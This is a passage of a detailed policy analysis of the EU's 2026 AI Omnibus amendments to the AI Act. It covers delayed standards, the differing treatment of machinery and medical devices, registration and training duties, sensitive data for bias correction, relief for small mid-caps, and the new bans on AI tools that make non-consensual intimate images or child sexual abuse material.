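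The standards for other duties, such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity, were still in development. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a public website on standards and quality, reports 18 published standards and 35 in development. The number published is a weak measure of readiness for the AI Act, because it includes documents such as a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

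The draft standard on risk management was in public enquiry in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN (2026). EN 18286 took just under a year to go from its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the EU would cite the risk-management standard in late summer 2027, about three months before the rules for Annex III systems start. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that companies need at least 12 months to get ready to use a standard, which would take them to late summer 2028 at the earliest. The Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is also not due until 2 September 2027.

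Faster work may also make it harder for outsiders to follow what the standards bodies decide. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Because of the presumption of compliance, those who draft a standard have a large say in what the law requires in practice.

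Because the dates are fixed, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from December 2027 even if the standards are incomplete, unless legislators amend the Act again. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have support for companies in place in time to avoid further delays, but there is no consequence if it fails. If it does fail, companies could ask for a second postponement on the same grounds as the first. The rights groups warned in June that industry would now use implementation problems to attack duties it disliked.

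## The different treatment of machinery and medical devices

When the high-risk rules for products start in August 2028, the AI Act will treat a factory robot differently from software that reads medical scans. The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. One round of negotiations failed over this question, and the outcome divided trade associations that had campaigned together.

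### What changes for an industrial robot

An AI system that stops a factory robot arm when it recognises on camera that someone is in the way is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The system is high-risk if it uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", because the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment for such safety functions.

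Under the 2024 AI Act, the robot's maker would have had to satisfy two laws. The Machinery Regulation deals with the dangers of the whole machine, such as crushing. The AI Act would have added requirements for the AI system, including risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs and human oversight. For instance, the maker would have had to check whether the system also recognises people who are crouching or using a wheelchair.

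The robot's AI system is still high-risk after the move because the article that classifies it still applies, but most of the duties that normally follow from this status no longer apply. In the text the EU published, only that article, a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing provisions apply directly to such systems from the start.

To replace the missing duties, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act that applies by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems, from data quality to cybersecurity, and its articles on quality management, storage of logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act.

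The robot's maker will therefore probably have to do much of the same work, but under one law and with requirements written for machines. Until AI standards for machinery exist, makers can follow the AI Act's standards, which will give them a presumption of compliance with the new requirements. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing on 27 May, advised makers not to wait for either set of standards. Even without harmonised standards, a maker has to assess risks against current technical standards, and it should follow the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

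### What stays the same for a diagnostic device

Software that marks possible tumours on scans remains subject to both the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). A parallel law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), covers tests on samples such as blood. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the vast majority of medical devices with AI need an assessment by an outside "notified body", which automatically makes them high-risk. Only a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves, such as certain devices in the MDR's Class I, may avoid that status.

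The AI requirements form part of the assessment under the MDR, and a suitably qualified notified body can check both sets of requirements, so a maker subject to both laws does not need two separate certifications. The maker can also add its AI procedures to its existing quality-management system. The 2024 Act already contained the core of this arrangement. The AI Omnibus clarified it and gave notified bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The maker still has to reconcile two sets of requirements, standards and guidance.

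The two products now compare as follows:

| | Robot that stops for people | Software that marks tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Product law | Machinery Regulation | Medical Devices Regulation |
| Place in Annex I | Section B | Section A |
| Source of the AI requirements | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them | AI Act |
| Start of the AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
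| AI Act duties for the factory or hospital as deployer of a high-risk system | None | Apply |
| Possible further relief | Depends on the content of the delegated act | The Commission may limit duplicate duties |

### A narrower definition of "safety component"

The AI Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which matters for every product in Annex I. Under the 2024 Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The new definition keeps both alternatives but specifies that a safety function must be the component's intended purpose, which the provider determines. A new exclusion covers features such as convenience or quality control, but not AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

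In the robot's factory, a program that sorts scratched parts from good ones would normally fall outside the definition of a safety component. A program that plans the arm's movements to save electricity is a safety component if a fault in it could make the arm hit a worker, even if its maker calls it optimisation.

In their June paper, EDRi and the other rights groups welcomed this safeguard but warned that companies could still present risky systems as optimisation tools. The test, which depends on the consequences of a failure, makes this harder. However, the maker applies the test first and does not have to register a decision that its product contains no safety component. An authority may therefore discover a misclassification only after an accident.

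During the trilogue, the German mechanical-engineering association VDMA proposed a narrower definition of "safety component" that would exclude components a product needs to function, to match machinery law. A maker could then have argued that a forklift's AI-controlled brake is not a safety component, because a forklift cannot work without brakes. Legislators did not adopt this wording. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an article published for the European Trade Union Confederation on 10 August, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn that any further narrowing could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category.

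Makers of connected devices got a separate clarification. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference, its AI does not become high-risk for that reason.

### Limiting duplicate duties in other sectors

For medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products still in Section A, the AI Omnibus offers only the mechanism for limiting duties where product law protects people equally well. The relief covers the technical requirements and most duties of companies in the supply chain, but not deployers' duties. vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide the Bavarian business association published on 16 July, points out that companies get no relief until the Commission has settled the details, which it must do by 2 August 2027.

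VDMA had asked for a rule that would automatically exempt a product's AI from the AI Act to the extent that more specific product law already covered the risk. Companies would have had relief sooner, but each would have decided for itself whether its sector's law was good enough.

The consumer organisation BEUC has the opposite concern. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) reported on 7 May that BEUC saw the mechanism as a back door for future deregulation, because the Commission could take more AI systems out of the Act without a new law. The final text makes this difficult because the Commission has to show equivalent protection for each duty it limits, and Parliament or the Council can block the result. Still, "equivalent" leaves room for judgement, which the Commission will exercise under pressure from industry.

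How much the mechanism helps medical-device makers depends on whether their main argument is right. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement of 7 May, the trade association MedTech Europe argued that the MDR and IVDR already set rigorous requirements and that the AI Act does not set a higher standard. If so, the Commission should find many duties it can limit. The recitals of the AI Omnibus suggest otherwise. They state that the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements product law "without duplicating" it.

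### How industrial AI held up the negotiations

On 12 March 2026, a day before the Council adopted its position, industry associations asked legislators to move sectors with their own product-safety laws from Section A to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) lists 48 signatories, including Orgalim, MedTech Europe, the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging equipment and health software. VDMA is not on the list, but it wanted the same change at least for machinery.

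Parliament supported such a move for medical devices too, while the Council wanted to keep the AI Act's direct requirements, according to MedTech Europe. In April, the association's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defended Parliament's position, arguing that it did not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for medical devices. Supporters could thus present the move as changing where the rules stood without changing how strict they were.

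Within the Council, Germany pressed for more relief. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website that relayed a Reuters report, described Germany as leading a group of governments that wanted lighter duties for makers of regulated products containing AI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for lighter rules for industrial AI, and VDMA said before the deal that his call came "at exactly the right time". The trilogue of 28 April ended without agreement after about 12 hours. Köver reported that the talks failed over AI in products that sector laws already regulate.

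Two days later, ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) again argued for merging the two sections, saying this would avoid costly double testing of industrial robots and other products. "Double testing" is misleading, since the AI Act already made its requirements part of the product's existing assessment, though the maker would still have had to prepare evidence for two laws.

The Council presidency, which negotiates for the governments, tried to find a middle way. VDMA's trilogue paper lists five of its ideas:

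- a mechanism for limiting duplicate duties
- a deadline for guidelines on combining procedures under the AI Act and product law
- a new definition of "safety component"
- a clarification that risk management need not cover risks the AI system does not affect
- a guarantee that makers keep their choice of assessment procedure

VDMA considered these insufficient. It recommended keeping the original provisions if machinery could not move to Section B, because a halfway solution might create even more confusion.

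The deal of 7 May combined the two approaches. The law included all the presidency's ideas except the clarification on risk management, and moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained German pressure, and the rights groups also name that pressure as a major factor. Their agreement makes this explanation more credible because they wanted opposite outcomes. The law cites overlaps and the "specific nature" of machinery but does not explain why the same reasoning should not apply to medical devices.

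### A win for machinery but not for medical technology

On the day of the deal, DIGITALEUROPE called it a "major win" for manufacturers and a "missed opportunity" for medical technology. In a statement the same day, *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), the German digital association Bitkom called the agreement a good signal for industrial AI and asked legislators to extend the approach to medical devices and radio equipment.

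ZVEI also kept campaigning after machinery got relief. On 5 June 2026, its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2025), still included a request for the AI Act to exempt all products that EU product law already regulates.

MedTech Europe said on 7 May that this was not the outcome it had sought. Its tone was milder by 4 June. MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted that the postponement reflected one of the group's key recommendations, but it overstated the delay by giving the old start date as August 2026 instead of August 2027. COCIR had campaigned with MedTech Europe and DIGITALEUROPE for a single set of rules, including in talks with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

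These associations now hope to achieve their aim through the ongoing revision of the MDR and IVDR. DIGITALEUROPE points out that the Commission proposed removing the overlap for medical devices in December 2025. The rights groups fear that the machinery decision will be used in this way as a precedent for other sectors.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

DIGITALEUROPE claimed on 7 May that moving machinery "eliminates up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs" for a typical small or medium-sized firm. In the March letter, however, the same amount is the whole initial cost of complying with the AI Act.

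The letter gives two cost estimates for a small or medium-sized company that develops a high-risk system. The lower is up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 each year after that. The letter attributes both of these amounts to the Commission, but its footnote gives a specific source only for the €319,000, the original 2021 impact assessment.

The higher estimate, €600,000, comes from *European AI Standards*, a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel. It was published by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture-capital firm. According to the letter, the estimate includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for external certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. The letter says the costs would reduce such firms' profits by 30–40%, which at €600,000 implies a yearly profit of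 €1.5 million to €2 million. A less profitable firm would lose a larger share.

A machinery maker would save the full €600,000 only if it faced no comparable AI requirements in future. But the Commission must add requirements on risk management, documentation, quality management and monitoring to machinery law, so the maker will still need staff for this work. It will also still pay for an outside assessment where the Machinery Regulation requires one. A firm whose machines contain no high-risk AI saves nothing, because it would not have had these costs anyway.

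The actual saving is the cost of reconciling two laws. This may be substantial for a small company, but neither the letter nor the press release includes an estimate of it. DIGITALEUROPE presented an estimate of the total cost as the cost of the duplication alone.

### Workers' rights and machine safety

The rights groups mainly object that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory can also affect how employers treat workers. In their June paper, EDRi and its partners say machinery law was not designed to cover matters such as bias, surveillance, worker monitoring, human oversight, data governance and the ability to contest decisions. They point out that AI in machines can influence the pace of work and how tasks are allocated.

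Hartmut Rauen of VDMA argued before the deal that simplification need not create loopholes, because the law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI. This is partly true; for example, the Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving control systems to stay within their defined task and movement space. But Rauen's argument is about accidents, and the rights groups' objection is mostly about other issues.

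The final law partly answers the objection about human oversight and data governance because it requires the Commission to add the AI Act's rules on both to machinery law. Whether it will cover bias is less certain, since the Commission can add only "health and safety requirements". A camera that recognises some workers less reliably than others is clearly a safety problem, but a machine that sets a faster pace for some workers than others may not be.

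Software that monitors and evaluates workers is high-risk under Annex III, and moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I does not change that. The position is less clear for a single system that both protects and monitors workers, because the AI Omnibus has a rule for systems that fall under both Annex III and Section A but none for those under both Annex III and Section B. The AI Act's right to an explanation of decisions covers only Annex III systems, so it would not have applied to the robot's safety system even without the move.

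Workers lose more because the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. It requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A hospital that introduces the tumour software will have this duty from August 2028, but a factory that introduces the robot will not. General workplace-safety law still applies to the factory.

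Ståhl and Romani also fear a gap in safety rules. They give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. However, the Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving safety systems to allow the recording of data on their safety decisions, so Ståhl and Romani go too far in claiming that machinery law contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

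The article describes the two years until August 2028 as a period without the AI Act's safeguards. Moving machinery out of Section A did not cause this gap, because the duties for robots would have started on the same date anyway. But the move adds a risk of further delay. If the Commission misses its deadline, or if Parliament or the Council blocks the delegated act, the AI Act's own duties do not take effect instead. The AI Act's standards cannot fill such a gap either, because, as Ståhl and Romani argue, a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They want the Commission to finish well before the deadline and to publish a timetable showing how it will carry over each safeguard.

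## Changes to public registration, staff training and the use of sensitive data

While industry associations campaigned over machinery, rights groups campaigned to keep a requirement to register certain AI systems in a public database. It covers systems used in an Annex III area, such as welfare, that their providers have declared not high-risk. The Commission wanted to abolish the requirement, but legislators kept it with a shorter database entry. They reached similar compromises on staff training and on using sensitive data to correct bias.

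### Registering systems that providers exempt

A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), without needing an authority's approval. As a check, the 2024 Act required the provider to document its assessment and, under Article 49(2), to register the system in the EU database. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the original list of required information, which included a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the system was available.

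The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have kept the documentation requirement for exempt systems but ended the registration requirement. The Commission argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a disproportionate burden. This argument assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, and the public entry helps others check whether they do.

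The burden was also small. In their January opinion, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities cite the Commission's own estimate that at most 1,485 companies would have saved €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. The Commission expected the whole bill to save roughly €297 million to €433 million. The law firm William Fry nevertheless wrote in its summary, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), that the change "significantly reduces the administrative burden".

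The authorities called the savings negligible and warned that providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption without proper analysis. They added that buyers can use the public entry to check a system before adopting it. In their June paper, EDRi and its partners pointed out that regulators could still have asked for a provider's written assessment, but would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves.

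The business group DIGITALEUROPE wanted the registration duty abolished. It called its recommendations for simplifying the AI Act "broad industry consensus", although small firms had told the Commission they preferred guidance to changes in the law.

Legislators kept the duty to register but deleted the summary of grounds and the list of countries from the form. In a recital in the published EU text, they call registration crucial for public accountability and present the shorter form as more proportionate. The deletion can save providers very little, since they must still write down their reasons.

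The rights groups count the survival of the registration duty as a success. In its blog post *AI Omnibus* (2026) of 11 May, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) credited civil society with stopping the Commission's "most dangerous proposal". The joint paper from June, which ECNL co-signed, is less celebratory. It describes Article 6(3) itself as a victory for industry lobbyists in the original negotiations and objects that the public now gets less information about how companies use the article.

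### What an outsider can learn about a welfare tool

Suppose a company sells software that sorts and summarises benefit applications for caseworkers. It claims the exemption because the software only prepares the ground for a human decision. (A tool that profiles individual claimants, for example by scoring how likely each is to commit fraud, cannot be exempt.) The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, an online version of the amended list, shows what a researcher would find in the database:

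| Information in the database | Tool registered as high-risk | Exempt tool, 2024 Act | Exempt tool, amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the tool is still on the market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data the tool uses and how it works, in brief | Yes | No | No |
| Legal condition for the exemption | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of the provider's reasons | Does not apply | Yes | No |
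| Countries where the tool is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate entry by the public agency that uses it | Yes | No | No |

The researcher can still compare the tool's stated purpose with the condition the provider relies on. If the provider claims a "preparatory task" but describes software that recommends which claims to refuse, the mismatch is visible. ECNL's statement that the database loses the justification for an exemption is therefore slightly too strong. The database loses the provider's explanation of why its tool meets the legal condition, but still lists the condition itself.

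Losing the list of countries may matter more. A benefits agency must register its own use of a high-risk tool, with summaries of its impact assessments, but not its use of an exempt one. The list was therefore the only direct clue in the database to where an exempt tool was available. Without it, a researcher who suspects that a tool treats claimants unfairly may have to search procurement notices or file information requests in several countries.

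Article 49(4) puts registrations for policing and migration in a non-public section of the database, and the AI Omnibus did not change this.

The registration duty will have little practical effect before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules that define which systems are high-risk.

### The training duty is weaker but still binding

Legislators weakened the AI-literacy duty, as the joint paper says, but The Next Web was wrong to report in July that the EU had dropped it. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them, so a company that does nothing breaks the law.

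The original duty required companies to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but only to their "best extent". The new version drops the sufficient level as the goal and adds that companies need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. An authority can still object if a city gives its caseworkers no training on their new AI tool, but it will find it harder to object to a short course that teaches them little.

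The Commission had wanted to replace the companies' duty with official encouragement, arguing that a single rule did not suit all companies and particularly burdened smaller ones. The proposal attributes the first point to unnamed stakeholders and the second to unspecified data.

The data protection authorities replied that official encouragement should add to the companies' duty, not replace it, and that regulators could issue guidance to help. Parliament also wanted to keep a duty on companies, in proportion to what they do, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law-firm article on the legal website Mondaq. The final law combines a weaker duty on companies with official support. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national governments coordinate, must adopt recommendations.

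Rights groups object that the new duty is less direct and harder to enforce. They worry that staff with little understanding of AI will not challenge its output when they allocate welfare or use predictive policing, and will do poorer impact assessments. In their June paper, they compare such staff with professionals in safety-critical jobs, whom nobody would allow to operate complex systems without proper training.

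That comparison is weaker for high-risk systems, because their deployers will still have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Commission never proposed removing this separate duty. But it covers the people who oversee a system, not everyone who works with it, and for Annex III systems it starts only in December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's main training requirement for a welfare office.

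The amended duty may even put some large companies at greater risk of fines. The AI Office can now fine companies under its sole supervision, such as a firm that makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, which appears to include the training duty in Article 4. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's general list of breaches that carry such fines omits the training duty, so for other companies the penalty depends on national law.

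### When companies may use sensitive data to correct bias

A city might use an AI tool to score applications for business licences, and the tool might reject 20% of applicants. If a fifth of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority, that rate could result from rejecting 16% of the majority and 36% of the minority. To check for such a gap, the city has to know or estimate who belongs to which group. The GDPR forbids organisations to use such sensitive data unless an exception applies.

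The 2024 Act provided such an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a replaces it and extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A recital uses risk scoring for permits and licences as an example. Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
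- Technical limits restrict reuse, and state-of-the-art measures protect the data, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
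- Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data.

Users of the new, wider permission must also show that the bias is likely to harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

The Commission's looser version required the use of sensitive data to be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. The data protection authorities asked for the old standard of strict necessity to apply in all cases and for examples of systems outside the high-risk category that justify the exception. Legislators followed both recommendations.

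The ban on sharing the data protects people but could limit a deployer's ability to correct bias. In the licence example, the city holds the applicants' data while the vendor controls the model. The city could measure the gap in rejection rates and report it to the vendor, but could not hand over the ethnicity data for retraining. Deleting the data is also a problem because bias can return after an update, and the city would then have to collect the data again.

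### Detecting discrimination or exposing sensitive data

The data protection authorities and the rights groups disagree about whether the wider permission is justified. The authorities supported it in principle. They acknowledged that using sensitive data creates extra risks for the people it describes, but argued that undetected bias may harm many more people once a system is in use. They also noted that no list of high-risk systems can cover every system that might discriminate.

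The joint paper accepts that the law contains safeguards but calls the exception worrying because it could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The Data Omnibus would add further exceptions. AlgorithmWatch, in its summary of the joint paper, agrees that detecting bias matters but does not want it to become a reason to use sensitive data routinely. ECNL argues that companies have other ways to address discrimination and that the 2024 Act already provided for bias correction in high-risk systems.

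ECNL also says the change goes against the data protection principles of necessity, proportionality and data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose requires). That objection is hard to maintain against the final text, which requires strict necessity, deletion, and checking alternatives first. The groups' doubts about pseudonymisation are better founded, as they cite recent research in which advanced AI tools easily re-identified people in pseudonymised data. The law does not rely on pseudonymisation alone, but a leak from a poorly secured test set could still reveal a person's ethnicity or health.

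The groups also object that regulators will find it harder to detect misuse of sensitive data in systems outside the high-risk category, because these systems are exempt from most of the Act. The GDPR still applies in full, and the data protection authorities consider themselves the main supervisors of Article 4a. They can demand a company's records, but the article does not require the company to tell them beforehand that it is using the data. Misuse may therefore stay hidden until someone complains or an authority happens to inspect the company.

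The benefits of this permission are also uncertain. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias and correct it, but Article 4a expressly creates no such obligation for anyone else, so companies may use people's sensitive data without any assurance that those people will get a fairer system.

The timing adds to this imbalance. Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026 so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules, but the duty to correct bias in Annex III systems starts only in December 2027. No business association is known to have taken a position on Article 4a. The Commission presented the change as a way to help companies comply with data protection law.

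### Impact assessments before a system is used

Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must, before first using a high-risk system, assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission's proposal did not change this article. According to the rights groups, some industry actors wanted to remove the assessments or replace them with the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR already requires.

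The rights groups consider it a success that the separate assessment survived. The amended article lets a deployer cross-refer to its data protection assessment, or copy in relevant parts, where that assessment already meets an obligation under Article 27. ECNL had recommended cross-references in its own guide. The joint paper, however, warns that deployers might claim that the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the rest.

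The law does not allow that, but the concern is realistic because the two assessments have different purposes. A benefits agency could show that it stores claimants' data securely without examining what happens to a family whose payment the system wrongly delays. Much will depend on the questionnaire that the AI Office must develop for deployers. If it has separate questions about access to services, human oversight and affected groups, a cross-reference to a document about data security will clearly leave those questions unanswered.

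ECNL says data protection assessments are not published, but public authorities that use high-risk systems must put summaries of their data protection and fundamental rights assessments in the EU database. The public will be able to read these summaries, except in entries on policing and migration.

### Rights bodies' access to documents

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights may need a company's AI documentation to investigate a complaint. Article 77 of the 2024 Act let them request it directly from the provider or deployer. They now have to ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and must get the documents from the company if necessary.

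The rights groups call this disappointing. They expect delays and weaker independent oversight, especially of systems used by police and migration authorities. They see some value in a recital confirming that rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach companies directly. Data protection authorities have such powers under the GDPR, but an equality body that lacks them under national law depends on the new route.

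The data protection authorities welcomed a single contact point because it would reduce companies' administrative work, but they doubted that it would always be more efficient. Legislators granted some of their requests by requiring the market surveillance authority to respond without undue delay and by leaving the independence and existing powers of rights bodies unaffected. But they did not adopt a proposed clarification that the market surveillance authority only passes on requests and cannot decide whether they are necessary. The final article still gives a rights body access only to documents it needs for its mandate and does not specify who decides what it needs, so disputes are possible. No business statement on the change was found.

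### Relief for small mid-caps

Small mid-caps are companies just above the limit for small and medium-sized enterprises. According to the joint paper, they have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million, though these limits may rise to 1,000 employees and €200 million. These companies may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system, and the outside bodies that assess products must accept it. They may also adapt their quality management to their size, as long as it remains rigorous enough to ensure compliance.

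A company with a turnover of €140 million that breached the high-risk rules would normally face a fine of up to €15 million. As a small mid-cap, it would face at most 3% of its turnover, or €4.2 million. This lower limit does not apply to fines for prohibited practices.

The Commission argued that small mid-caps grow and innovate faster than smaller companies but face similar administrative burdens, and that they should not have to meet the full rules for large companies all at once. Few companies stand to gain. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a comparison of the negotiating texts from 8 May, shows that Parliament put small and medium-sized enterprises at 99.8% of all EU companies, and small mid-caps are only part of the remaining 0.2%.

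The rights groups reply that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its AI can do, since a firm with a few hundred employees can sell surveillance software. The data protection authorities similarly noted that AI scales easily. For example, a small team can supply a hiring tool that screens applicants across Europe.

The groups do not claim a success on this point, but the final text addresses part of their objection. Legislators kept Parliament's wording of the recital, which, unlike the Commission's, limited the relief to cases where it was appropriate and preserved the Act's level of protection. A small mid-cap must also meet the same requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight as a large company. The simplified form, which the Commission has to design, will determine whether an inspector can verify this from the company's documentation. ECNL complained in May that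 the Commission had yet to clarify what "simplified" would mean.

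## The ban on AI tools that make sexual images without consent

Most of the AI Omnibus delays or loosens duties, but it also adds two bans to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that make intimate material of real people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, including to tools already on the market.

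Rights groups agree that these harms are severe. They object to the wording of the ban on non-consensual material and to the way legislators added both bans.

### What the two bans cover

The first ban covers realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. It does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to the AI making or altering that material, but consent to the original photo is not enough.

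The recitals in the published EU text define intimate parts to include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They apply "realistic" to the person's face, voice or body, not to the setting. A believable nude of a politician on the moon would therefore count as realistic, but a cartoon would not.

The second ban uses the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It covers entirely synthetic material and has no exception for consent. The only exception is where national law provides a defence, for example for police investigating a crime.

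Many general-purpose image tools could produce such material if someone tried hard enough, so the law limits both bans to three situations:

- A provider offers a system in the EU whose intended purpose is to make the banned material.
- A provider offers a system with another purpose, but the banned material is a foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
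- A deployer uses any system for the purpose of making the banned material.

### A nudifier app and a general image model

A "nudifier" app turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. If a company advertises its app for undressing other people, the intended purpose is clear and the company may not offer it in the EU.

The company might instead tell customers to upload only photos of themselves and claim that its purpose is lawful. This is unlikely to help, because the recitals expect such a service to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Without one, fake nudes of other people are still a foreseeable result, and the app lacks adequate safeguards.

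Whether the ban applies to a general-purpose image model depends entirely on the model's safeguards. The recitals suggest several, such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and letting people report abuse. A provider does not need all of them, but its measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

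The rules lead to these results for adult material:

| Example | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offering an app for undressing photos of other people | Yes | Intended purpose |
| Offering a general model that readily makes fake nudes and has no effective filters | Yes | Foreseeable result without adequate safeguards |
| Offering a general model with state-of-the-art safeguards and fixing reported gaps | No | Adequate safeguards |
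| A film studio tricking that model into making a nude of an actor who has not consented | Yes, for the studio | Use for a banned purpose |
| An advertising agency making landscapes with an unfiltered model | No, for the agency | Lawful use |
| Offering a tool that makes nudes only of adults who have verifiably consented | No | Explicit consent |
| Offering a tool that shows colleagues in underwear without their consent | No, if no intimate parts are visible | Outside the definition |
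| Offering a tool that only brightens existing nude photos | No | Does not increase exposure |

The underwear example is a considerable gap, because such a picture can also humiliate the person it shows.

The ban also largely excludes private users, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reported instead that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may be committing a crime under national law, but is probably not breaking the AI Act. The Act protects the classmate mainly by making such tools harder to find.

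### The case for acting at once

Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the ban to Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament and one of its lead negotiators on the AI Omnibus. In the recitals, the legislators describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, particularly against women. They say it can cause lasting psychological harm and that AI makes it possible on a large scale. They also warn that synthetic child abuse material risks normalising sexual violence against children, and say the spread of nudifier apps had created "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition".

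Without the new ban, the AI Act would have dealt with fake nudes mainly through its rules on labelling deepfakes. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued in the Commission's 2 December press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, that neither transparency nor removing an image after the harm is done is nearly enough.

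A good argument for banning the tools as well as the images is that a victim who gets one picture taken down can face another the next day, because the app can make a new one in seconds. Removing the app prevents many future pictures, but only if people cannot easily switch to a similar app.

In the recitals, the legislators also claim that the ban clarifies companies' obligations and so serves the AI Omnibus's stated purpose of addressing "implementation challenges". That link is weak because the ban was a new rule. The AI Act had no specific ban on such tools that companies could have found difficult to implement.

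### Could the ban reach lawful material?

In their June paper, EDRi and eight other rights groups warn that the ban relies on "potentially overbroad" ideas of intimacy and sexual content. They fear it could harm consensual adult material, sex workers, information on sexual and reproductive health, content moderation and research. They also argue that providers should not be liable merely because someone can misuse a general-purpose system or bypass its safeguards.

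The final wording addresses much of this. Consensual material is lawful, as are nude drawings and anatomical illustrations that do not depict an identifiable person. The recitals specifically allow medical simulations with the patient's consent, or without it in an emergency. If a user tricks a general-purpose system once, the provider is not in breach as long as its safeguards were adequate and it responds to the misuse. The groups acknowledge that the distinction between the three situations matters in theory, but they remain cautious.

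Concern about how companies will react is justified. A provider that lets a banned image through risks a very large fine, while one that refuses a lawful request usually loses little. Providers may therefore block all nudity, which the law neither requires nor prevents. That would include a sex worker's pictures of herself or a health organisation's guide to breast examination.

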